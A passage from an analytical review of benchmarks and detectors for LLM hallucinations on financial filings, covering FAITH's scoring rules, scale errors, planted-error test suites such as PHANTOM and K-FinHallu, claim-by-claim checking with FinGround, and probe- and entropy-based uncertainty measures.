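The weaker models' scores changed a lot between the pilot and main sets. GPT-4.1-nano's score more than doubled, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 19 points. Their unit scores moved in the same directions, from 62.3% to 92.1% for GPT-4.1-nano and from 95.3% to 42.5% for Llama. Much of the change may therefore come from how the models wrote their answers rather than how well they read the tables.

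Llama also made many scale errors, giving the right digits but the wrong magnitude, for example "$150" instead of "$150 million". Financial tables often state "in millions" only in a heading, so a model that copies just the cell loses the scale. Zhang and colleagues calculate that forgiving these errors would raise Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. The second figure must refer to the number alone, because only 42.5% of answers had the right unit and the overall score can't exceed that. It should therefore be compared with the 40.9% of answers that had the right number. That makes the gain about 17 points, so scale errors account for more than a quarter of Llama's wrong numbers.

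Scale errors probably also explain why Llama did better in the main set on calculations with two measures (53.3%) than on simple lookups (34.7%). A lookup usually returns a dollar amount, so the model can get it wrong by leaving out "million", which can't happen with a ratio.

Whether a test should forgive scale errors depends on how the answers will be used. An analyst who reads that a large company earned $150 will notice the error at once, but a program that transfers answers to a spreadsheet will copy the wrong figure. These errors may be easy to fix, because a program can read the scale from the table heading and attach it to the figure.

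### The Mohawk Commons example

Zhang and colleagues describe one hard item, a sentence about an investment fund, Fund V, buying a 90% interest in a venture. The venture had bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. The amount Fund V paid for its interest, $20.2 million, was hidden.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. This is wrong because the venture paid for the centre partly with its owners' money and partly by borrowing. A table elsewhere in the report gives the reporting company's 18.1% share of the property and its $7.2 million share of the mortgage.

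Gemini 2.5 Pro used that table and divided $7.2 million by 18.1% to get a whole mortgage of $39.7 million. Subtracting this from the price left $22.4 million for the owners to pay, and 90% of that is $20.2 million.

Such errors are hard to catch. Here, every number in the wrong answer comes from the filing, the multiplication is correct, and the result is plausible. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to know that buyers usually finance property partly with loans, and then look for the loan.

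Gemini's $39.7 million is slightly too low, since 7.2 divided by 0.181 is 39.78. With exact arithmetic, the same method gives $20.1 million. The item is also less reliable than it seems, because the table rounds the mortgage share to the nearest $100,000, and that rounding alone allows any answer from about $19.8 million to $20.3 million. The method also assumes that the loan balance in the table was the balance at the time of the purchase. A model could reason correctly and still miss the printed figure by $100,000, which would count as wrong under FAITH's scoring rule.

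### When two numbers count as the same

A scoring program has to compare the values of two answers rather than their text, because "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" are the same amount. FAITH's program first converts each number to its full value. It finds each number's precision, meaning the place of its last nonzero digit, so 1,230,000 is precise to the nearest ten thousand. Finally, it rounds both numbers to the coarser of the two precisions and checks whether they are equal.

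The program compares units separately. It treats "$", "USD" and "dollars" as the same unit and requires the answer to include every unit in the true value.

Rounding to the coarser precision avoids penalizing a model for sensibly answering "$1.2 billion" when the report has $1.23 billion. As the table shows, the rule also counts as correct some answers that few analysts would accept.

| True value | Answer | Both rounded to the nearest | Result |
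|---|---|---|---|
| $1.23 billion | $1,230 million | $10 million | match |
| $1.23 billion | $1.2 billion | $100 million | match |
| $1.23 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | match |
| 18% | 20% | 10 percentage points | match |
| 18% | 21% | 1 percentage point | no match |
| $20.2 million | $20.1 million | $100,000 | no match |

In the third row, the model's answer is $230 million too low but is still marked correct. An answer of "20%" would match almost any true margin between 15% and 25%. The rule therefore allows the most error in the vaguest answers, while a precise answer that is off by half a percent is marked wrong.

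The published pseudocode leaves some doubt about what the program does, because it identifies the coarser precision but then divides by a different, undefined quantity. If that quantity were the finer precision, the program would reject both "$1 billion" and the reasonable "$1.2 billion". The written explanation specifies the coarser precision, as does Zhang and colleagues' description of the released scoring program on their project page. A bank that wants to reuse the program should first test it on the pairs in the table.

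It is unclear how much this affects the published scores, because it depends on how often the models gave very round answers. But lenient marking is a known fault in financial tests. *FinanceReasoning* (2025), which repaired four public sets of financial questions, lists it among five common problems, which also include unsolvable questions and incorrect reference answers.

A limit on the relative error would be safer for most figures. The 0.5% tolerance that Guo and colleagues use would reject "$1 billion" for $1.23 billion and "20%" for 18%, and it would accept $20.1 million for Mohawk Commons. But it would be too loose for figures that must be exact, such as a payment due to a client.

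### Faulty items in the FAITH data

Readers can use the pilot study to estimate how many FAITH items have no answer in the tables. The three labelling models agreed that 287 of the pilot numbers were answerable, but the experts disagreed about 11 of them (3.8%). If the same share holds in the main set, about 92 of its 2,406 items are unanswerable. Claude Sonnet 4's published error rate of 4.4% corresponds to about 106 items, so unanswerable items could account for most of its apparent hallucinations.

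They probably account for fewer than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong number on only 2.2% of the items, about 53, so if there really are 92 unanswerable gaps, it must have filled many of them correctly. This could happen if a neighbouring sentence contains the number, the lenient matching lets a guess through, or the experts missed a valid calculation. The model may also have seen the report in training, because the 10-K filings have been public since 2024. In that case it would be recalling the sentence, and the score would overstate how well it reads tables.

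Another problem is that the three models that decided which items to keep were also among the 16 tested. Zhang and colleagues dropped any number that one of the three classified as unanswerable, including numbers for which that model had only failed to find the calculation. In the pilot, this rule would have removed 24 of the 300 numbers that the experts considered answerable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may exclude the hardest and most ambiguous cases and so make the test slightly too easy. They also note that the data covers only American filings, which limits what the scores can show about other accounting standards and reporting styles.

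The pilot set is the best evidence against both objections. Experts had confirmed that all 300 of its items were answerable, and the labelling models were not used to select them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 5% of the items wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 got 7% wrong and GPT-4.1 got 10.3% wrong. The strongest models of 2025 therefore did misread or miscalculate figures they were given, and faulty items can't explain all their errors.

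The pilot doesn't give a reliable error rate for the main set, though, because it covers only nine companies and includes the 24 numbers that the labelling models would have rejected, which are probably harder than average. Claude Sonnet 4 made 21 errors on the pilot set, all of which could in principle be among those 24. Scores on the other 276 numbers, which both the experts and the models accepted, would be a fairer comparison.

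Faulty test items don't always change the results much. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) tests how well models find financial data in several languages. Two experts reviewed a tenth of its items, spread across languages and document types, and correcting the mistakes they found moved the scores on those items by at most 1.4 points. That is minor for a model that scores 60%, but it would be a large part of the 4% error rate of a model that scores 96%.

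A bank that builds a similar test from its own reports can focus its checking on the answers that the scorer marks wrong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this before its main run and corrected the reference answer whenever it was wrong. Human labels also need checking, because the human baseline in that study was only 82.8% accurate, with a hallucination rate of 2.8%.

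Reviewing only the failures finds faulty reference answers that lower a model's score but misses errors that raise it. If the scorer accepts "$1 billion" for $1.23 billion, nobody will look at that answer again. The bank should therefore also review a random sample of the answers marked correct. It could use reports that it has never published, so that a model can't answer by remembering the sentence.

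## Planted errors and the detectors tested on them

A firm that uses a detector to screen its model's answers before staff see them needs to know how many hallucinations the detector will miss. Measuring this requires a large set of labeled answers, and collecting enough natural errors is slow. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 404 questions in dialogues about Korean finance. Only 19 of the 808 answers contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation. At that rate, a tester would have to generate and check about 17,000 answers to find 400 such errors.

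Planting errors is much quicker. The tester adds an error to a correct answer, and so knows the true label from the start. The tester can also make as many errors of each kind as the test needs, including kinds that models rarely produce on their own.

### PHANTOM

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, introduced a test suite of this kind that several later projects use. Each item has a question, a passage from a filing and an answer, and the detector has to decide whether the passage supports the answer.

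The passages come from four types of American filing: the 10-K, the 8-K, the 497K (a mutual fund summary) and the DEF 14A (the statement a company sends shareholders before a vote). Each starts at about 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a sound answer and a hallucinated answer to each question, and human experts checked a subset of these seed items.

Ji and colleagues then surrounded the seed passages with real text from filings to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. The question, answer and evidence stay the same, so a change in a detector's score must come from the added text or the position of the evidence.

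*PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, Thrift's (2026) review for the accounting site Beancount.io, lists some of the detectors' F1 scores on the short seed passages. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 0.916, but it had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage. Qwen3-30B scored 0.882 when it reasoned before answering, higher than any closed model tested, and 0.848 when it didn't. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did only slightly better than chance.

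All the models did worse as the contexts grew longer. A 10-K often exceeds 100,000 tokens, so even the longest context in the test covers less than a third of such a report. Fine-tuning a 7B model (training it further on examples of the task) substantially improved its detection.

### Answer length gives the label away

Chen and colleagues audited PHANTOM by comparing 15,443 pairs of hallucinated and sound answers without using a detector. The hallucinated answers were more than twice as long on average.

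| Words per answer | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 | 76.5 |
| Sound | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 | 35.0 |

A program could therefore do well on this test without reading the filing, by flagging every answer of 28 words or more. It would catch every hallucination, because none is shorter, and accept at least half of the sound answers, because their median length is 25 words. Its accuracy would be at least 75% and its F1 at least 0.80. This makes the language models' scores of 0.85 to 0.92 less impressive, although those scores come from the seed items alone, where answer lengths may differ somewhat.

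Fine-tuning on PHANTOM rewards a model for using length as a shortcut, which could account for part of the improvement, though the models may not have used it. In a bank, a detector that relied on length would accept a bare, incorrect "21%" for Norhaven's margin and flag a careful explanation of the correct 18%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of each answer's wording came from the passage by counting the three-word sequences that appeared in both. The median share was 34% for hallucinated answers and 55% for sound ones. A simple cutoff would still misclassify many answers, because some sound answers are almost quotations and others are loose paraphrases. A quarter of the sound answers shared no more than 15% of their sequences with the passage, less than most hallucinated answers did.

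The planted errors also lack variety. Ji and colleagues classify 81.3% of them as misrepresenting the passage, 17.9% as adding something that can't be verified from it, and 0.8% as contradicting it. A detector's overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects the last two kinds.

Testers can look for such giveaways before they test any detector. If a rule based only on length does better than chance, they need to rewrite the answers until it doesn't.

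### Planting nine kinds of error

To compare kinds of error, Chen and colleagues took 454 PHANTOM questions and tried to plant nine different errors in the answer to each. A separate check tested whether each new answer was a hallucination and whether it was of the intended kind. A detector based on an unnamed language model then judged the answers.

| Kind of error | Successful plantings | Miss rate |
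|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM's own style | 66.3% | 46.8% |
| Faulty reasoning | 88.1% | 38.2% |
| Departure from the instructions | 87.2% | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 100.0% | 26.4% |
| Invented reasoning | 99.8% | 23.6% |
| Wrong entity | 78.8% | 17.6% |
| Wrong period | 97.1% | 11.1% |
| Wrong figure | 88.1% | 6.8% |
| False regulatory claim | 99.6% | 5.3% |

The check matters because attempts to plant an error often fail. A third of the attempts in PHANTOM's style produced answers that were still sound. Without the check, a detector that correctly passed those answers would have been counted as having missed errors.

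This detector was best at catching false regulatory claims, despite Chen and colleagues' warning about invented obligations. It was worst at catching errors in the style of PHANTOM, and second worst at catching faulty reasoning. It named the right kind of error in only 44.7% of cases, partly because it never correctly used two of the nine labels, which its prompt probably didn't offer.

For most kinds of error, the detector missed answers that differed a lot from the correct one more often than answers with a small edit, a result Chen and colleagues call counter-intuitive. One possible reason is that a changed number directly contradicts the passage, while a long addition may not contradict it at all.

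The audit's miss rate stayed between 19% and 24% whether the context was short or long, whereas PHANTOM found that long contexts make detection harder. PHANTOM's comparison is the better test of length because Ji and colleagues lengthened the context around the same question, while the audit appears to have compared different questions.

### A detector that flags everything

The detector's overall accuracy in the audit was 80.2%. Of the 4,085 usable answers, 3,654 were hallucinations and 431 were sound answers in which the attempt to plant an error had failed. A program that flagged every answer would have been 89.4% accurate.

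That program would be useless, since staff would have to check every answer. The detector is much better than its accuracy suggests. Chen and colleagues don't report its false alarms, but the miss rates in the table imply about 797 misses, and an accuracy of 80.2% means about 809 mistakes in total. That leaves about 12 false alarms, or 3% of the sound answers. The estimate is rough, because other scores in the paper are inconsistent with these miss rates for some kinds of error.

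| Detector | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 89.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Original detector | 80.2% | about 22% | about 3% |
| Two-stage detector | 95.6% | 5% at most | 32% at most |

Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. In the audit, that share was nearly nine in ten, which would be extraordinary in a working system. If it were one in 20, the program that flags everything would be 5% accurate and the original detector about 96%. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate don't vary with the share in the same way, so a test report should give both.

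The last row of the table describes an improved detector that Chen and colleagues designed after studying the original one's mistakes. It first decides whether an answer is hallucinated, then names the kind of error. It made 181 mistakes, and the published scores don't show how many were false alarms. At least 44 must have been misses, because they involve kinds of error that were almost always planted successfully. The other 137 could all be false alarms, which gives the upper limit of 32%.

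The 95.6% is a poor guide to how the two-stage detector would perform in use. The detector is told to compare each answer with the question, the passage and the correct answer. A deployed detector wouldn't have the correct answer, and a bank that already had it wouldn't need the model's answer. The task is closer to grading natural answers against a reference. Chen and colleagues also tested the new design on the same examples they had used to guide it, so it may do worse on new ones.

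### Small edits in Korean dialogues

Bank customers often ask follow-up questions, so an answer can contradict something the system told them earlier. For this reason, Cho and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank built their test suite from conversations. GPT-4o played both the customer and assistant in 202 dialogues of four to eight turns. The documents came from South Korea's financial regulator and its consumer agency.

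GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each planted one error in every dialogue, which gave 404 hallucinated samples and 404 sound ones. Human annotators reviewed them all. Most edits changed only a few words, such as a number, a financial term or a qualifier. In some cases the models left the answer alone, and the researchers replaced the supporting passages with similar ones that lacked the evidence. In others they replaced a sound answer with an abstention. Cho and colleagues count wrongful abstentions as hallucinations, even though an abstention may not invent anything.

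They published each detector's precision (the share of its flags that were right) and recall (the share of hallucinations it caught). Half the samples contain no hallucination, so readers can calculate the false-alarm rate from these two numbers.

| Detector | F1 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.860 | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.849 | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.823 | 23% | 11% |
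| GPT-4o | 0.733 | 22% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 | 4% | 88% |
| Flags everything | 0.667 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.655 | 47% | 9% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o missed about the same share of hallucinations, but GPT-4o raised three times as many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest miss rate because it flagged nearly everything. Qwen3 8B had a lower F1 than the program that flags everything, but most of its flags were right, so a bank could still get some use out of it. F1 can therefore mislead in the same way as accuracy. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

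Detectors also had trouble with abstentions. The closed models recognised wrongful abstentions but tended to flag justified ones as faults too. A bank that used such a detector could block responses in which its system rightly declined to answer.

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on another 2,624 dialogues. This raised Qwen's accuracy from 68.8% to 89.6% on a harder version of the test, in which the detector also had to classify abstentions. GPT-5 scored 85.5%. Qwen reached only 82.2% when the training examples had labels without explanations. GPT-4o had planted all the errors in the training dialogues and half of those in the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-4o writes errors.

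The model used to plant errors affects how many are caught. When GPT-4o had to write an answer that missed the point of the question, it often drifted to another topic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of these answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead used related information from the same document, and the catch rate fell to 68%. Larger Qwen3 models were better at spotting changed numbers and qualifiers but hardly any better at spotting misused financial terms.

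### Errors hidden in long documents

A detector usually judges one short answer. Some test suites, such as *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, instead measure whether the model can find errors planted in a long document, as a human reviewer would.

In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also ask the model to explain and correct the errors it finds. To make the errors realistic, they had five models write roughly 200 long financial texts, and experts sorted the recurring mistakes. The researchers used these mistakes to derive nine ways to plant errors, then put one to three errors in each of 1,800 samples of Chinese financial text.

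The 19 models tested often failed to find the faulty sentences. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average F1 for locating errors was 40.0 for wrong facts, 21.5 for faulty logic and 20.6 for misused terms. The best model on the whole task, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, scored 67.2. Three models trained specially for finance scored between 11.8 and 22.8, while the general-purpose Qwen3 8B scored 38.7.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models can explain errors but struggle to correct them. For faulty logic, explanations scored 24.3 points higher than corrections. But that score averages three measures, two of which compare the model's text with a reference text. The third comes from language models acting as judges, which gave explanations 62.8 and corrections 62.2. The judges' scores were also almost equal for facts and terms. The corrections may have been worded differently from the reference, so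 the evidence for the paper's conclusion is weak.

Real documents may also contain errors of their own, which complicates testing. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, a test that isn't specific to finance, experts inserted inconsistencies by hand and GPT-5 found 64% of them. The researchers also examined 196 problems that GPT-5 reported in 50 research papers and judged 136 to be real inconsistencies that the original authors had missed. A program that scores only against the planted errors would count all 136 as false alarms, so someone should read at least a sample of the apparent false alarms before reporting the false-alarm rate.

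### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A detector could do well on planted errors and still miss the mistakes that a bank's own system makes. Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, argues that planted errors written by a language model are too obvious. According to the paper, a real system seldom invents a corporate acquisition and is far more likely to copy a number from the wrong column.

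Agand's solution is VeNRA-Data, a set of 8,320 records in which a program plants most of the errors. The program uses four methods, illustrated here with the Norhaven figures.

| What the program changes | Example |
|---|---|
| It swaps one input to a calculation for another number in the document and recalculates | The margin uses adjusted operating income and comes out at 21% |
| It replaces a figure with one from a neighbouring table cell | The answer gives the 2024 margin, 15%, for 2025 |
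| It changes the year in the question, or swaps the document for an unrelated one | The question now asks about 2024, but the answer is still 18% |
| It changes a scale or a name | Revenue becomes $400 billion |

These methods reproduce two of the errors in the original Norhaven answer almost exactly. They also avoid most of the giveaway found in PHANTOM, because changing a number hardly affects an answer's length. When the program changes only the question or the document, the sound and unsound answers are identical.

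A program that plants errors can create a true statement by accident, such as when two neighbouring cells contain the same number. Agand therefore had GPT-4o audit the planted errors, and accepted one automatically only if the model's verdict or reasoning pointed to the planted value. Another model or a person handled unclear cases. This check probably removes some errors that GPT-4o missed, which would make the test easier than it should be.

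Agand trained a small detector, VeNRA Sentinel, on these records and tested it on 812 others. It classified both the sound answer and its altered version correctly in 93.0% of 228 pairs. It caught 83.6% of errors that models had made naturally, such as wrong answers from FinanceBench. It wrongly flagged 18.5% of the sound answers that apparently had no altered version, compared with at most 7% of those in the pairs. The detector therefore missed a larger share of errors and raised false alarms at a higher rate outside the planted pairs.

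The false alarms would cause trouble in daily use. If 50 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the detector would catch about 42 of them but also flag about 176 sound answers, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

Agand also reports that the detector beat much larger models, but that comparison used only 46 pairs. The detector scored 91.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.4%, a difference of five pairs. Three of the six larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to give their verdict in a single token, with no room to reason. Unlike Agand's detector, none of the six had been trained on the four methods.

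Cho and colleagues offer some evidence about natural errors. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers from a working financial chatbot and flagged 960 as errors. Experts examined 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests a rate of about 22% across all the answers. Fabricated details were the most common kind, with 73 cases, and only 22 were wrong numbers. In another 65, the chatbot answered when its documents didn't contain the answer.

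This chatbot invented things more often than it got a number wrong. Agand's argument may hold better for systems that analyse company accounts, where most answers are figures. For a customer chatbot, a test suite with only shifted columns and swapped units would leave out the most common errors.

Every kind of error that Cho and colleagues planted also occurred in the chatbot's answers, but in different proportions. A tester can correct for the difference if the test suite reports a miss rate for each kind. The detector in Chen and colleagues' audit missed 6.8% of wrong figures and 26.4% of unsupported inferences, or 16.6% of an equal mix. If fabricated details are about as hard to catch as unsupported inferences, the chatbot's 73 to 22 ratio of fabricated details to wrong figures would raise the miss rate to about 22%. A bank has to grade a sample of its own system's answers to find its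 ratio.

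## Grading the answers that models actually give

To find out how often its own system hallucinates, a bank has to grade a sample of real answers. Nobody planted the errors in these answers, so the grader has to find them as well as label them. The usual method is to split each answer into single claims and check them one at a time. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a question-answering system that uses this method, explains that a checker judging a whole answer at once can miss one unsupported figure when the rest is sound.

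### Checking an answer claim by claim

Guo and colleagues built FinGround to do this for financial answers. A language model splits the answer into claims and sorts them into six types. For each claim, the system then looks for evidence in the retrieved text and tables, applies the check for that type, and marks the claim "supported", "contradicted" or, if it finds no relevant evidence, "unverifiable".

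Suppose Norhaven's annual report also gives revenue of $320 million for 2024, and the bank's system produces this answer: "Norhaven's revenue grew 25% to $400 million in 2025, the year it opened its Dublin office, and its operating margin was 21%. Its finance chief is Ana Reyes, and Article 112 of the capital rule sets its minimum capital." The table shows how FinGround's method would handle it.

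| Claim | Type | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $400 million in 2025 | Numerical | Match the value, unit, year and company with a table cell | Supported |
| Revenue grew 25% from 2024 | Comparative | Recalculate from $320 million and $400 million | Supported |
| The Dublin office opened in 2025 | Temporal | Compare the date with the report, which gives 2024 | Contradicted |
| The operating margin was 21% in 2025 | Computational | Divide $72 million by $400 million, which gives 18% | Contradicted |
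| Ana Reyes is the finance chief | Entity | Match the name and the role | Supported |
| Article 112 sets the minimum capital | Regulatory | Look up the article, which the search does not find | Unverifiable |

Three of the six claims fail, so the hallucination rate is 50% by claim. The last verdict is no stronger than "unverifiable" because a failed search could mean either that the article doesn't exist or that the document store is incomplete.

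To check the margin, FinGround chooses a formula from a library of 47 templates, takes the inputs from table cells and redoes the calculation. This check depends on choosing the right inputs. If FinGround took the adjusted operating income of $84 million by mistake, it would get 21% and mark the false margin as supported.

Splitting an answer into claims can also go wrong. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 non-financial answers. Only one claim misstated the answer and the model failed to extract only three, but 13 of the extracted claims made no sense without the surrounding text.

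Compound statements are a bigger risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when the splitter left such a statement whole, the checker tended to accept it on partial evidence. If the Norhaven claims about revenue and margin stayed together, the checker might accept the wrong margin because the two revenue figures are correct. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) has the splitter record a company, measure, value and date for each claim, which makes a bundled claim easier to spot.

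### How well FinGround works

Guo and colleagues tested the system on FinHalu, a set of 1,200 questions about 87 filings, with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The answers contain 4,847 claims. The researchers published hallucination rates for four of the six types.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Share hallucinated | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 31.2% | 19.7% | 0.881 |
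| Temporal | 18.7% | – | 0.923 |
| Comparative | 16.8% | 22.1% | 0.897 |
| Entity | 14.3% | – | 0.956 |
| Computational | 13.8% | 28.4% | 0.902 |
| Regulatory | 5.2% | 8.3% | 0.918 |

Overall, the detector caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of its flags were right. The regulatory score is weak evidence because it is based on only about 21 hallucinations. Regulatory claims made up 5.2% of the total, or about 250 claims, and 8.3% of those were hallucinated.

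Recalculation makes a large difference for derived figures. On 200 computational claims, FActScore, a general claim checker, caught 57% of the errors and FinGround caught all of them. FinGround did less well with small errors, catching 71.4% on 50 claims whose values were within 5% of the truth. An operating margin of 18.5% instead of 18% would count as a small error.

It isn't entirely clear whose labels these scores are based on. Guo and colleagues write that three financial experts labelled the claims, but they also describe the overall F1 of 0.914 as agreement with GPT-4o. Their detector is a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels, so agreement with GPT-4o alone would be weak evidence that the detector is accurate. Its score of 0.908 in a separate check against expert labels for 200 examples is more convincing.

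FinGround also rewrites the claims that fail. The researchers measured the effect on FinQA, a public set of calculation questions about company reports, and gave every system the same search results. FinGround reduced GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 11.3% to 3.6%, but it didn't increase the share of questions answered correctly, which was 75.8% without FinGround and 75.1% with it.

In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts put 1,847 queries to the system and reported 27 missed hallucinations, more than half of them in calculated figures. The paper gives a miss rate of 3.8%, but 27 is 1.5% of the queries, so the rate must use a denominator other than total queries. The analysts could report only the misses they noticed, so the true number is probably higher.

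Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, automatically checked 23,093 claims made in a system whose eight specialised agents turn market information into investment advice. They found no support for 12.6% of the claims. The evidence included the agents' own logs, so a claim that repeated an earlier agent's mistake could count as supported. The researchers have not yet compared the automatic verdicts with human ones.

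### A benchmark with text and graph facts

Some systems supplement the text of filings with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets such as (Norhaven, revenue in 2025, $400 million). Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested whether these facts help detectors in *FinReflectKG*. They call their benchmark FinReflectKG-HalluBench in the title and FinBench-QA-Hallucination in the text.

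Qwen3-235B extracted triplets from 10-K reports for the 2024 financial year. It then wrote questions and answers for each page from five to seven triplets, naming the triplet and the lines of text behind each answer. The researchers selected 300 pages on which an automatic filter had rejected at least one question or answer. Nine of their own AI researchers and engineers labelled the answers, with one person labelling each. Of the 755 answers in the final set, 513 are grounded and 242 (32%) are hallucinated. Because the researchers chose pages with problems, the 32% is not the model's usual error rate.

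An answer counts as grounded only if both the text and the triplet support it. A true answer can therefore count as "hallucinated" if its triplet contains a wrong value. The annotators also rejected answers that left out a unit stated on the page. This strictness makes sense for an audit, where every answer needs a sound source, but it overstates the hallucination rate for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is true.

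Kumar and colleagues compared six kinds of detector:

- a general language model acting as a judge
- a smaller judge trained to spot hallucinations
- an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another
- a trained classifier that scores consistency
- a detector that marks unsupported passages
- an embedding method, which turns the answer and each line of the page into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are

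### The Matthews correlation coefficient

F1 is a poor guide here too. Kumar and colleagues count grounded answers as the positive class, so a program that approves all 755 answers catches no hallucinations but still has an F1 of 0.81. The entailment model approved about 98% of the answers and caught only 13 of the 242 hallucinations, yet it scored 0.809. The best detector scored 0.863.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem because it uses all four possible outcomes. Let *TP* be the number of hallucinations flagged, *TN* the sound answers passed, *FP* the false alarms and *FN* the misses. Then

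MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the labels. For a program that approves everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which testers conventionally count as 0. If a detector catches 150 of the 242 hallucinations and wrongly flags 80 of the 513 grounded answers, its MCC is (150 × 433 − 80 × 92) / √(230 × 242 × 513 × 525), or 0.47.

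| Detector | MCC, text only | MCC, text and triplets | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
| Vectara's classifier | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
| Lynx 8B, a trained judge | 0.374 | 0.185 | 51% |
| LettuceDetect, which marks passages | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
| Qwen embeddings | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 0.177 | 0.117 | 34% |

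Adding the triplets made every detector worse. The Qwen judge corrected 20 of its verdicts but got 93 wrong that had been right when it used the text alone. Nobody had checked the triplets by hand, and many had the wrong year, company or value. The judges tended to follow a triplet even when the text contradicted it.

The drop in performance may have been larger because the answering model worked from the same triplets. A wrong triplet could produce a wrong answer and then appear to confirm it. The embedding method's performance dropped the least, but on text alone even the weaker of the two general judges did much better. A bank with a similar system should probably give its detector the source text and leave out any unverified graph facts.

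All these scores are somewhat flattering, because Kumar and colleagues chose each detector's cutoff on the same answers they used to score it.

### Reading a model's internal states

The graders above all compare an answer with evidence. When there is no evidence, a tester can look for signs that the model is likely to be wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, to predict whether an answer was correct.

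The test used about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA, a similar set based on tables in annual reports. It covered three small open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A program produced the training labels by comparing the models' answers with reference answers. The probe therefore needs reference answers only during training.

Wang was most interested in errors that a model makes consistently. Each model answered every question eight more times, and Wang called an answer confident if all eight agreed with the original. On FinQA, 19% of all Qwen3-8B answers were confident but wrong.

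Wang reports accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3-8B's confident answers on FinQA, the probe scored 0.77, while the best single signal from the model's output scored 0.62. The probe's advantage over guessing is smaller than it looks, because in a pilot, a probe on an untrained copy of the model reached 0.63 from surface features of the text alone.

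A bank could use the probe to decide which answers people should review. If reviewers read the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious, they would find 45% of the errors, compared with 37% if they used the model's own ratings of whether each answer was true and 20% if they chose answers at random. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so in a batch of 1,000, reviewers would read 200 answers, find about 135 errors and miss about 165.

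The bank must run the model itself, because commercial providers don't normally expose activations. It also has to train a new probe for each task, because a probe trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC. The labelling program also counted answers that were off by a factor of exactly 100 or 1,000 as correct, so the probe never learned to flag most scale errors.

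### Measuring uncertainty from the output

Pawar and colleagues used only what a provider's interface returns. To calculate one of their measures, semantic entropy, the tester asks the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If seven answers give Norhaven's margin as 18% and three give 21%, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten incorrectly give 21%, the entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

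Depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group in between 39% and 99% of the hallucinated cases. The researchers grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, so two answers that differ by only one digit may also end up in the same group.

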